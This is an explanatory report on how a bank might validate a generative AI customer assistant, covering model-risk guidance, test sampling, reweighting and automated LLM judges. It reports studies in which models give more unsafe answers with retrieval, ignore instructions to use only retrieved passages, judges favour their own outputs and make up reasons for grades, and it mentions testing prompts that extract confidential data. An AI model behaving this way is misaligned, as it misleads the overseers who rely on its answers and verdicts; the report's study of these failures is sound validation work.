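Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to both banks and insurers. OSFI explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and includes models bought from vendors. Institutions rate the risk of each model and match the depth of their review to the rating. Although the guideline is not a statute, OSFI can more closely supervise an institution that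 falls short of it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines specifically for AI rather than extending its approach to models. Its consultation ran from November 2025 to the end of January 2026, and it proposed giving firms 12 months to adjust once the guidelines were final. The proposal covers generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions. Firms would judge materiality by an AI system's impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. MAS does not fine firms for failing to follow its guidelines, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of its overall risk.

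### The NIST profile and the EU AI Act

The most detailed advice on testing generative AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that doesn't supervise banks. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for AI risk, describes 12 risks, including hateful content and harmful bias, and suggests more than 200 voluntary actions. In July 2025, the White House asked NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, from the general framework, so banks can't assume that NIST's advice on bias won't change.

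The EU AI Act (2024) is the only one of these documents that is legally binding. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The assistant is not high-risk as long as it only explains rules and fees, though the Act still requires that customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the bank used the assistant to screen mortgage applicants, the high-risk duties would apply. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for those duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

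Since August 2025, the Act has also required vendors releasing new foundation models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content and give documentation to firms that build on the model. The Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the largest web domains from which the vendor collected text. A validator could learn from this list that a model's training text included a particular consumer-finance site, but not whether it included her test questions or whether the text about mortgages was accurate. These disclosures are more than American banks can demand under any US guidance, but much less than a data review would provide.

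### Coverage of the four kinds of test

The table compares the documents written for firms, so it omits the OCC framework and the state playbook, which are for examiners. "General" means the document contains a broad duty to test or control risk that a bank could read as covering the specific test.

| Document | Benchmarking | Sensitivity analysis | Bias tests | Toxic content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
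| US guidance, 2026 (not binding; excludes generative AI) | Suggested where theory is hard to evaluate | General: testing may compare alternative assumptions | Silent | Silent |
| PRA, SS1/23 (supervisory expectations) | Named as a test for monitoring | Named as a test for monitoring | Data should be free of inappropriate bias | Silent |
| OSFI, E-23 (supervisory expectations from May 2027) | General | General | Bias in data is a concern to manage | Silent |
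| MAS, 2025 proposal (guidelines) | General | General | Fairness is a separate area of control | General |
| NIST profile, 2024 (voluntary) | Check standard test sets when choosing a model; don't extrapolate from narrow tests | Sensitivity to prompts given as a reason why test sets may not predict real use | Standard test questions, comparisons across groups, prompts that change only the group | Test sets of hateful or harmful prompts |
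| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding law) | Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness | General: systems must withstand errors and inconsistencies | Providers must examine their data for bias | No test; the preamble mentions the spread of illegal or discriminatory content by general-purpose models |

The guidance does not cover toxic content because most of the banking documents grew out of the supervision of models that produce numbers rather than text, such as credit scorecards. Bias appears more often, but mainly as a property of data, and that approach is of limited use for a vendor's foundation model.

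The documents that name a test don't specify how many cases a bank should try or what result is good enough. Suppose the assistant treats customers from one group worse in 1% of conversations. A bank that tries 50 independent test conversations has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding no problem. With 500 conversations, the chance is under 1%. Both banks could truthfully report that they had tested for bias, and none of these documents gives supervisors a number for distinguishing the weaker test from the stronger one.

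### Whether banks should validate generative models anyway

Bankers, lawyers and former regulators disagree about what a bank should do with a model that the federal guidance leaves out. Some think the bank should validate it anyway. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies excluded generative AI because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not because banks can leave it ungoverned. The footnote supports this reading because it discusses governance and controls immediately after the exclusion.

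American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask, on safety-and-soundness grounds, how a bank tests and monitors generative AI and who provides effective challenge. This is more likely at national banks because the OCC's framework covers both testing and independent challenge.

The same article's argument about legal force is weaker. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the 2011 guidance to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, and the article suggests that the 2026 guidance could carry similar weight whatever its label. That finding did not make the 2011 guidance binding law, because the Act defines "rule" very broadly to determine what agencies must send to Congress. The 2026 guidance also excludes generative AI, so it could hardly impose duties on those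 systems.

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also thinks examiners have tools they can use now. State attorneys general want to go further than either camp and have Congress intervene, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, instead wants a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. Even according to the article that raises concerns about unanswered questions, applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing down careful projects. If validation had delayed the assistant by nine months, the longest delay that the Bank Policy Institute complained of, some 360,000 questions would have gone to phone queues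 or gone unanswered.

The difficulty with this position is that somebody has to establish that a use is low-risk. A brief review is enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes. But the assistant's risk depends on how often its replies are wrong and what customers do as a result, which the bank can't know without testing.

Supervisors have a better reason to wait than banks do, because detailed rules on this technology go out of date quickly. A rule from 2023 might well have told banks to test at a temperature of zero, a setting that some vendors' current models ignore. A bank without generative AI also loses little by waiting until the agencies have collected comments. But a bank that already runs the assistant sends 40,000 replies a month, and the mistakes in those replies harm its customers while it waits.

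Much of the disagreement is about what validation means. A bank can't complete the whole 2011 procedure for a rented foundation model. But if validation means independent testing of the application, in proportion to its materiality, then the case for lighter governance is an argument about how much testing each use needs rather than an objection to validation itself.

In that narrower sense, the hypothetical bank should validate its assistant. Customers make financial decisions based on replies that no employee has read, and the exclusion does not change that. If the bank finds the testing too expensive, it can cut the cost by limiting the kinds of questions the assistant answers, for instance by sending all questions about missed mortgage payments to staff.

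## Redrawing the validation plan for a generative application

A bank can't inspect the design or training data of a foundation model it rents, so it has to validate the application in a defined use instead. The invented bank has to validate the whole assistant as customers use it, answering questions about credit cards and mortgages. If the bank uses the same foundation model to summarize complaints, that is a separate application and needs its own validation.

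### Why the bank should test the whole application

A foundation model can behave quite differently once it has documents to work from, as the assistant does through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. With retrieval, unsafe answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and eight of the 11 models changed markedly.

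About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when all five retrieved passages were safe. The model sometimes turned harmless information into harmful advice, such as when it used a passage about police GPS trackers to explain how to evade pursuit. It also added material from its training, although it was instructed to use only the retrieved passages.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tried to separate the causes. They gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most unsafe replies when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were merely on topic, three models gave unsafe replies at roughly their no-document rate or below it, but Qwen-2.5-7B stayed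 clearly above its own. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe with either on-topic or answer-bearing ones.

These were mostly small or older models, and the questions were about topics like explosives rather than banking matters like late fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the stronger models in the earlier study, rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when the passages were safe. The effect on a current model may therefore be small, but a bank can't tell whether it is from the vendor's tests of the model alone. TEVV-Athlon (NIST, 2026), a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems, also starts from the application, and evaluators can adapt it to each use.

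The definition of the use should include its limits. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for examiners suggests that a bank record what a system is not designed to do and who may use it. If branch staff start pasting customers' letters into the assistant to draft replies, the validators' approval doesn't cover that use, because they never tested it. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommend further analysis and a review of controls before a bank extends a model to a new use.

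The validators should also record which version of each part they tested, and test through the route customers use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that the same prompt and settings can produce different results in the development and live environments.

### The eleven reviews in the Wells Fargo framework

Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep the structure of the 2011 guidance and fill it with tests for generative models. They propose six reviews of conceptual soundness and five of outcomes:

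| Review | Compared with older models | What it would involve for the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Conceptual soundness** | | |
| Choice of model | Altered | Read the research on the foundation model and the developers' reasons for choosing it |
| Data quality | Partly carried over | Look for personal data, and check samples and human labels, as for older text models; also try prompts designed to extract confidential information |
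| Specification | Altered | Ask why the developers chose these instructions and settings, and whether the text fits the model's input limit |
| Explainability | Altered, and largely unsolved | Trace each fact in a reply to a retrieved passage |
| Fairness | Altered | Compare replies across groups of customers, or use standard bias test sets |
| Benchmarking | Carried over | Compare the assistant with another model, other instructions or a simpler method |
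| **Outcomes analysis** | | |
| Performance and replication | Altered | Grade replies on several qualities, and record the settings needed to reproduce them |
| Robustness | Carried over from older text models | Add misspellings or reorder the passages, and see whether the meaning of the reply changes |
| Weakness detection | Carried over | Find the kinds of question on which the assistant does unacceptably badly |
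| Hallucination | New | Look for invented facts |
| Toxicity | New | Run a large set of replies through a program trained to detect toxic language |

In this framework, robustness testing is the form that sensitivity analysis takes. Fairness and benchmarking are part of the conceptual soundness review, which for the scorecard mostly meant reading documents and data. For the assistant, both require running the application and examining its replies.

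The five outcomes reviews assess only the reply, so a bank could complete all eleven reviews without learning whether customers paid fees they could have avoided. To find out, it would have to match a sample of conversations to the customers' accounts and check who then paid a late fee and who asked for the waiver.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose these tests but report no results from using them. They set no sample sizes or pass marks. They would restrict a model with an "unacceptable degree of toxicity", for example, but don't say what score would be unacceptable. Their framework is a useful checklist and unusual in covering the whole of validation, but they provide no evidence that a bank following it would catch the missing fee waiver.

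### Building the test population

All but the first three of the eleven reviews depend on asking the assistant questions, so the choice of questions largely determines their results. If the validators ask only simple questions about fees, these eight reviews will all look good.

The validation plan should begin with a list of uses. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, recommend stating a model's purpose, limits and likely failures before writing any tests. The assistant's intended uses include explaining fees, payment dates and mortgage rules. But customers can also be expected to ask which mortgage to choose, write in Spanish, or describe a fraud in progress. Some people will try to make the assistant say something embarrassing.

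Next, the validators need real questions from users. Once the assistant is running, they can take these from its logs and remove personal details. Before launch, the best substitutes are probably transcripts of phone calls and searches on the bank's website.

Validators can also generate questions. Sudjianto and colleagues group a bank's documents by topic, draw documents from every group and have a language model write questions about them, ranging from simple facts to problems that require combining several sources. *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a similar method to produce tests for programs that classify Amazon reviews. Generated questions cover parts of the library that no customer has asked about yet. However, a question written from a policy document nearly always has an answer in the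 library, and it tends to use the bank's own vocabulary, whereas a customer might write "was in hospital, do i still get charged". Generated questions should therefore supplement real ones, not replace them.

The validators then sort the questions into groups. Software converts each question into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Because clustering works less well on such long lists, Sudjianto and colleagues first shorten them with a method such as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts differ most. A common clustering method, k-means, then looks for the K groups that make this sum as small as possible:

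Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Cₖ} ‖x − μₖ‖²

Here x is the shortened embedding of one question, Cₖ is a cluster and μₖ is the average of the embeddings in it. Each question belongs to the cluster whose average is nearest to x.

Someone at the bank still has to read a sample from each cluster, because the software groups questions by meaning without accounting for the consequences of a wrong answer. "When is my mortgage payment due?" and "What happens if I can't make my mortgage payment?" may well end up in the same cluster, although an error on the second could do far more harm. The validators should split such a cluster by hand.

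They then use stratified sampling, drawing test questions at random from every cluster, either in proportion to cluster size or with more from the important clusters.

Some dangerous situations are so rare that even this method will miss them. The validators can write those cases themselves, with help from the staff who handle fraud and complaints. One case might involve a customer about to transfer her savings to a scammer. These cases shouldn't count towards an average, because they aren't a random sample. The validators should report each one separately, and a single bad reply may be enough to delay the launch.

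### Reweighting the results

If the validators test rare questions more heavily than customers ask them, a plain average of the results will be wrong. In this invented example, they draw 200 questions from each of four clusters, and graders decide which replies are acceptable:

| Cluster | Share of real questions | Acceptable replies | Bad replies expected per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card fees | 50% | 196 of 200 (98%) | 400 |
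| Card payments and disputes | 34% | 194 of 200 (97%) | 408 |
| Mortgage rules | 15% | 188 of 200 (94%) | 360 |
| Missed mortgage payments | 1% | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 |

The plain average is 738 out of 800, or 92.3%. To estimate the rate for real customers, the validators multiply each cluster's result by its share of real questions and add up the products:

0.50 × 98% + 0.34 × 97% + 0.15 × 94% + 0.01 × 80% = 96.9%

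At 40,000 questions a month, that is about 1,250 bad replies. One in five customers who ask about missed mortgage payments gets a bad reply even though the overall figure looks respectable, so the validators should report results for each cluster as well as the total.

The weighted figure has a standard error of

√(Σ wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ)

where wₖ is a cluster's share of real questions, pₖ is its rate of acceptable replies and nₖ is the number tested. Here it comes to 0.69 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 95.5% to 98.2%.

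A simple random sample of 800 questions would have given a slightly more precise overall estimate, with a standard error of 0.61 points. But it would have contained only about eight questions on missed mortgage payments. If 20% of replies to those questions are bad, there is a 17% chance that all eight replies would have been fine and the validators would have missed the problem.

Researchers often recommend stratified sampling for its precision. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) report efficiency gains of up to ten times over simple random sampling on image data in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that, of several ways to group search queries, topic clustering reduced variance the most. The Pinterest team nevertheless chose an in-house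 model that was easier to connect to its systems.

Such gains depend on how much results differ between clusters, because stratification removes only the variance between them. In the invented example, three clusters that make up 99% of the questions all score between 94% and 98%, so drawing the 800 questions in proportion to each cluster's real share would reduce the standard error by only about 1% compared with a simple random sample. The bank's main reason to use clusters is to test enough of the rare questions.

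Reweighting also helps when customers' questions change. Suppose interest rates rise, and the four clusters' shares move to 40%, 29%, 25% and 6%. With the same test results, the overall rate falls to 95.6%, and bad replies rise to about 1,750 a month, although the assistant is no worse at any kind of question. This calculation takes minutes, but it assumes that the questions within each cluster still resemble those the validators tested.

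Losing questions can distort a test too. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), researchers rewrote test questions in different writing styles. The rewriting failed more often at some difficulty levels than others, which could have left too many easy questions, so the researchers weighted each level back to its original share. The bank would need a similar correction if its validators discarded questions on which graders disagreed, since those are probably the hard ones.

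The bank wants to know how well the application answers customers' questions in general, not just the 800 in the test. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST now distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error above is for generalized accuracy, and it is valid only if the validators drew their questions at random from those that customers ask.

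### What evidence a vendor can supply

Vendors often publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and known weaknesses. A bank can use it to review the choice of model and can turn each listed weakness into a group of test questions. Published safety results can also help a bank draw up a shortlist. An and colleagues found that models that were safer without retrieval mostly remained safer with it, but Qwen's results show that a bank shouldn't assume this of any one model.

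The bank can't learn from a system card how often its assistant will omit the fee waiver, because the vendor tested the model without the bank's instructions, documents or customers, and perhaps with different filters. Princeton researchers told NIST that their preliminary findings from a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were consistent with reports of a gap between benchmark scores and real-world results for AI agents.

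The bank can learn from version notes that something has changed and sometimes what the vendor meant to improve. A note that the new version "follows instructions more closely" is a reason to test again, because the assistant's two pages of instructions may contain a badly worded rule that the old version did not follow.

The bank has to secure other evidence by contract. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, summarizes US guidance on outside suppliers as a life cycle of planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Negotiation matters most for validation, since the bank will have less leverage after it signs. The bank should ask for notice of changes, access to a dated version of the model, and reports of serious failures at the vendor's other customers.

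It also needs permission to run its tests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their study because asking their harmful questions would have broken the vendors' terms of service. A bank that tests for toxic replies or dangerous advice could have the same problem and lose access to the model during validation.

The Federal Reserve and OCC accept validation of vendor products by internal or external reviewers, so several banks could in principle share one independent review of a foundation model. The agencies also consider it sound practice for a bank to evaluate its own customizations. For the assistant, these include the instructions, the document library and the search program, which a shared review would not cover.

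The contract should also let the bank leave the vendor. Quartz (2026) reported that US banks have to show examiners how they would end their reliance on a vendor whose system is compromised. Google advises banks to consider whether they can move their data and systems to another supplier. A new foundation model would make the assistant a different application, so the bank would have to validate it again. It could reuse its test questions and compare the replies cluster by cluster.

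## Grading free text: automated scorers and their errors

People can grade 800 test replies once, but a bank can't afford to have them do it again after every change to the assistant. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having three people grade each of 2,000 replies, at $25 an hour, would cost between $5,000 and $7,500, whereas two language models did it for $77.81.

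Validators therefore use automated scorers, programs that grade outputs in place of a human. A scorer is also a model and makes mistakes, so a failure rate measured with one partly reflects the scorer's own errors.

### Kinds of scorer

| Scorer | What it takes in | What it returns | Example for the assistant | A typical mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | A reply and the correct answer | Match or no match | Check that the reply contains "$30" | Rejects "thirty dollars" and accepts "$30 a day" |
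| Entailment model | A source passage and a statement | Probabilities that the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither | Check each sentence of a reply against the policy documents | Accepts a faithful copy of an outdated policy |
| Classifier | A reply | A probability for each of a fixed set of categories | Flag replies that recommend a particular mortgage | Misses phrasings unlike its training examples |
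| Language model as judge | A question, a reply, written criteria and often the source documents | A grade, usually with an explanation | Decide whether the reply leaves out the fee waiver | Reacts to tone or length instead of content |

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three ways a judge can work: picking the better of two replies, scoring one reply on a scale, or answering yes or no to each item on a list of criteria. For the customer who paid late, the criteria might be that the reply gives the $30 fee, mentions the waiver and avoids promising that staff will grant it. The yes-or-no format suits validation best, because a validator can see which item a reply failed.

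A cheaper kind of scorer, the typed decision model, appeared in 2026. It returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found that a typical language-model judge cost 37 times as much.

### Calibrating scores to human labels

Sudjianto and colleagues distrusted language-model judges when they published their testing method in November 2024. They argued that a judge may share the misconceptions of the model it grades, and that a bank can't explain one opaque model's output with another's. They proposed using simpler scores calibrated to human labels instead.

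After generating test questions from clusters of documents, the validators collect the assistant's replies and the passages it retrieved. They split these texts into sentences and convert each sentence into an embedding. The similarity of two sentences with embeddings a and c is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, c) = (a · c) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖c‖)

To measure whether a reply is grounded in the passages, the software finds the closest passage sentence for each reply sentence and averages these similarities. The reply sentence with the lowest similarity is the most likely to be made up. To measure completeness, the software finds the closest reply sentence for each passage sentence and averages those similarities. Two other scores, calculated in a similar way, measure whether the passages and the reply are relevant to the question.

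The completeness score could catch a missing waiver, because the passage sentence about it would have no close match in the answer. But it would also lower the assistant's score for leaving out everything else in the five passages, most of which the customer doesn't need. Sudjianto and colleagues allow validators to give important sentences more weight, but someone has to choose the weights. Cosine similarity is also poor at detecting negation, since "staff can waive the fee" and "staff cannot waive the fee" share nearly all their words. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore offer an entailment model as an alternative for groundedness.

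The validators then ask people to label a sample of replies as acceptable or unacceptable. A logistic regression turns each score s into the probability that a person would accept the reply:

P(acceptable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bs))

The last step, conformal prediction, identifies replies that the scorer can't label with enough confidence. It needs a separate sample of replies labelled by people. Suppose the bank has 99 of these and will tolerate a 10% error rate. For each one, the software calculates 1 minus the probability the scorer gave to the label a person chose, then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results. If that result is 0.7, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3 when it scores a new reply. A reply with a 90% chance of being acceptable keeps only the "acceptable" label. A reply with a 55% chance keeps both labels, so it goes to a person for review.

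The labels kept will include the human label for about 90% of replies, provided the new replies come from the same population as the labelled ones. This rate is less certain when the labelled sample is small. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) calculates that with 50 labelled cases, there is about an 11% chance that the true rate is below 85%.

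The 90% also covers the replies that keep both labels, which can't be wrong. If 40% of replies keep both, all the errors fall among the other 60%, where the error rate could reach 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) addresses this problem with a judge that abstains when it is unsure. The method uses human labels to set the abstention threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit.

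That later method calibrates a language-model judge, the kind of scorer Sudjianto and colleagues wanted to avoid. Embeddings also come from neural networks that nobody can interpret, which weakens their objection. Staff at Prometeia, an Italian firm that validates generative AI for financial institutions, now accept judges under certain conditions. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues call for treating a judge as a "structured evaluator, not a source of truth".

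### What sways a language-model judge

The best-known fault of judges is favoring an answer because it comes first or second. This has almost disappeared from recent models. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question in the same order. The difference was 37 and 21 in every 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026. All eight typed decision models still had the fault, but a bank can remove it by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

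GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five of the 2026 judges marked down a better answer when it was padded. Emotional tone affects both old and new judges. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The bank should still check that its judge doesn't penalize sympathy, because the assistant may well express it to a customer who has been in hospital.

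A judge may also favour text from its own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 doctors' questions and then rank all the answers with their sources hidden (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026). They compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other seven judges' rankings of the same answer, so that better answers would not be mistaken for self-preference. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

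Model judges can still favor their own outputs when the grading criteria are objective. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that software could check, so they could identify the judges' errors. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed solutions as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On simpler instructions such as "no commas", most of the 12 judges were also more likely to pass their own failures, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

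Yang and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when 20 models compared answers of roughly equal quality. Eight preferred their own answers, nine those of other models, and three had no clear preference. If a judge and the assistant use the same model, the bank therefore can't predict which way the judge will be biased. It is safer to use a judge from another vendor and check its verdicts against people's.

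Automated judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a typed decision model made on medical replies. Three language models repeated the error in 56% of their verdicts, whereas the expected rate was 28% if their errors were independent. The three models' combined verdict did not beat the best single judge on any of the study's data sets, although the researchers chose that judge after seeing the results. However, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models produced marks closer to the experts' than those of the best single model.

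### Agreement with experts in finance and law

Simple percentages overstate how well two graders agree when most replies are good. If each accepts 95% of replies at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, without reading any of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

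A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the two careless graders score 0.

On finance and law tasks, good automated judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), the two better judges had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports values from 0.64 to 0.84 between judges and three finance professionals. Personal preference is harder to match. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), finance professionals and people with investment experience chose between two pieces of personalized financial advice, and the judge made the same choice 78.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

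When experts disagree, an automated scorer's close agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the scorer is accurate. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts rated how satisfied the parties to a mediation would be, and their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.34. People also disagree about what counts as toxic.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) traced such disagreement to the marking rules. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges agreed wherever the rules were explicit. Where the rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split and nearly all the LLM judges followed the majority. If the bank's staff can't agree whether a reply must mention the waiver, they should settle the question in the criteria rather than leave it to the LLM judge.

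Similar averages can also hide poor agreement. In *BenGER* (2026), a judge's average mark for German legal solutions was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, though the reviewers typically differed among themselves by 24 points. In a stricter test of whether a judge could replace an expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by AI. The sample was small, but the failure is relevant because the bank's judge will grade only text written by AI.

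The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared two judges of financial answers with a human grader. The judges agreed with the human 91.4% and 90.0% of the time, but one tended to be stricter than the human and the other more lenient. A bank using the stricter judge would report a higher failure rate for the same replies.

### Correcting the failure rate

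If the bank knows how often its scorer errs in each direction, it can correct the result. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. The flagged replies include bad ones that it caught and good ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

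true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose the assistant's scorer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 12% of replies. The true rate of bad replies is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3%. Of 1,000 replies, about 93 are bad, and the scorer flags about 75 of them, along with about 45 good replies.

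Correcting for an automated judge's errors can change a score substantially, even when the judge is usually right. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. It marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, while the humans marked 28.0% wrong, because nearly all its errors were good answers that it rejected.

The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and any error in these estimates carries into the answer. If the specificity is really 0.90, the true rate falls from 9.3% to 2.9%. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in a standard error, which for the rate of bad replies is

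√[f(1 − f)/n + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀] ÷ (se + sp − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n test replies, r is the corrected rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good replies that people labelled. Suppose the bank scores 800 randomly chosen replies and has labels for 100 bad and 100 good ones. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3% to 15.4%. A bank that treated the two error rates as exact would report 6.3% to 12.3%. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.)

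Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity estimate. With labels for 400 good replies instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 5.3% and 13.4%.

The bank could instead skip the scorer and have people grade a random sample. A sample of 200 human grades would give an interval of about 5.3% to 13.4%, as narrow as the scorer achieves with 500 labels. Lee and colleagues found that, on one widely used set of chatbot comparisons, none of seven judges beat human grading with the same number of labels, although a judge did on an easier set.

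The scorer becomes worthwhile when the bank tests repeatedly, because the bank can reuse the labels. The correction still works if the share of bad replies changes, provided the scorer's two error rates stay the same. Those rates may differ by topic, since a scorer could be reliable on card fees and poor on mortgage rules. The bank can estimate separate error rates for each cluster of questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a more elaborate method that also allows for such differences.

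Collecting labels for bad replies is slow. If 9.3% of replies are bad, people would have to read about 1,070 random replies to find 100 bad ones. Labelling only the replies that the scorer flagged would be quicker, but it would leave out the bad replies the scorer missed, so the estimated sensitivity would be too high. *Damage Predicts Recovery* used a sound compromise in which a researcher labelled all 252 answers on which two judges disagreed, plus 252 on which they agreed, and weighted the two groups by their real shares of all answers.

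### Why most flags for rare failures are false

The same scorer is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose again that 12 of the assistant's 40,000 monthly replies wrongly tell a customer that she can skip a mortgage payment. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the scorer catches about 10 of them. With a specificity of 0.95, it also flags 5% of the other 39,988, or about 2,000. About 0.5% of its flags are correct, compared with 62% when 9.3% of replies were bad.

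Checking these flags at two minutes each would take staff about 67 hours a month. The specificity would have to be about 99.98% for half of the flags to be real, and confirming this would require many thousands of labelled good replies. The correction formula doesn't help, because a tiny error in the specificity would be larger than the rate the bank wants to measure.

A second scorer could check the flags. If its errors were as frequent as the first scorer's and independent of them, about 108 flags would remain, including 8 real ones. But scorers often make the same errors, so more false flags would probably remain. The bank can also run the scorer only on questions about missed payments, where the failure is more common and there are fewer good replies to flag by mistake.

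### A validation file for the scorer

Informa Connect recommends that a judge have its own validation file, with defined criteria, calibration against experts, sensitivity testing, change control and periodic challenge. For the assistant's judge, the file might contain the following:

| Entry | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Criteria | The yes-or-no questions, with examples of replies that pass and fail, and a record of how staff settled disagreements |
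| Configuration | The judge's exact version, instructions and settings, and the documents it sees |
| Human labels | How the bank chose the replies, who labelled them, and the kappa between labellers |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity for each cluster of questions, with confidence intervals |
| Tests of the judge | Verdicts on replies with the waiver deleted, padding added or the tone changed, and on repeated runs |
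| Permitted uses | What the bank may decide from the judge's grades, and which replies a person must read |
| Changes | Which changes to the judge, its instructions or the assistant require new labels |

Agreement scores based on too few human labels can be unreliable. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared automated judges with a legal expert on 30 documents and found the agreement scores too uncertain to rely on. Tests of a judge should also include deliberate errors of the kind the bank fears most, because a judge that usually agrees with people may still fail to detect a missing waiver.

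Payzun and colleagues warn that judges can make up the reasons they give for a grade. A validator can use an explanation to find the sentence in dispute, but should check that sentence against the policy document before accepting the grade.

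## Benchmarking against other models, simpler methods and standard test sets

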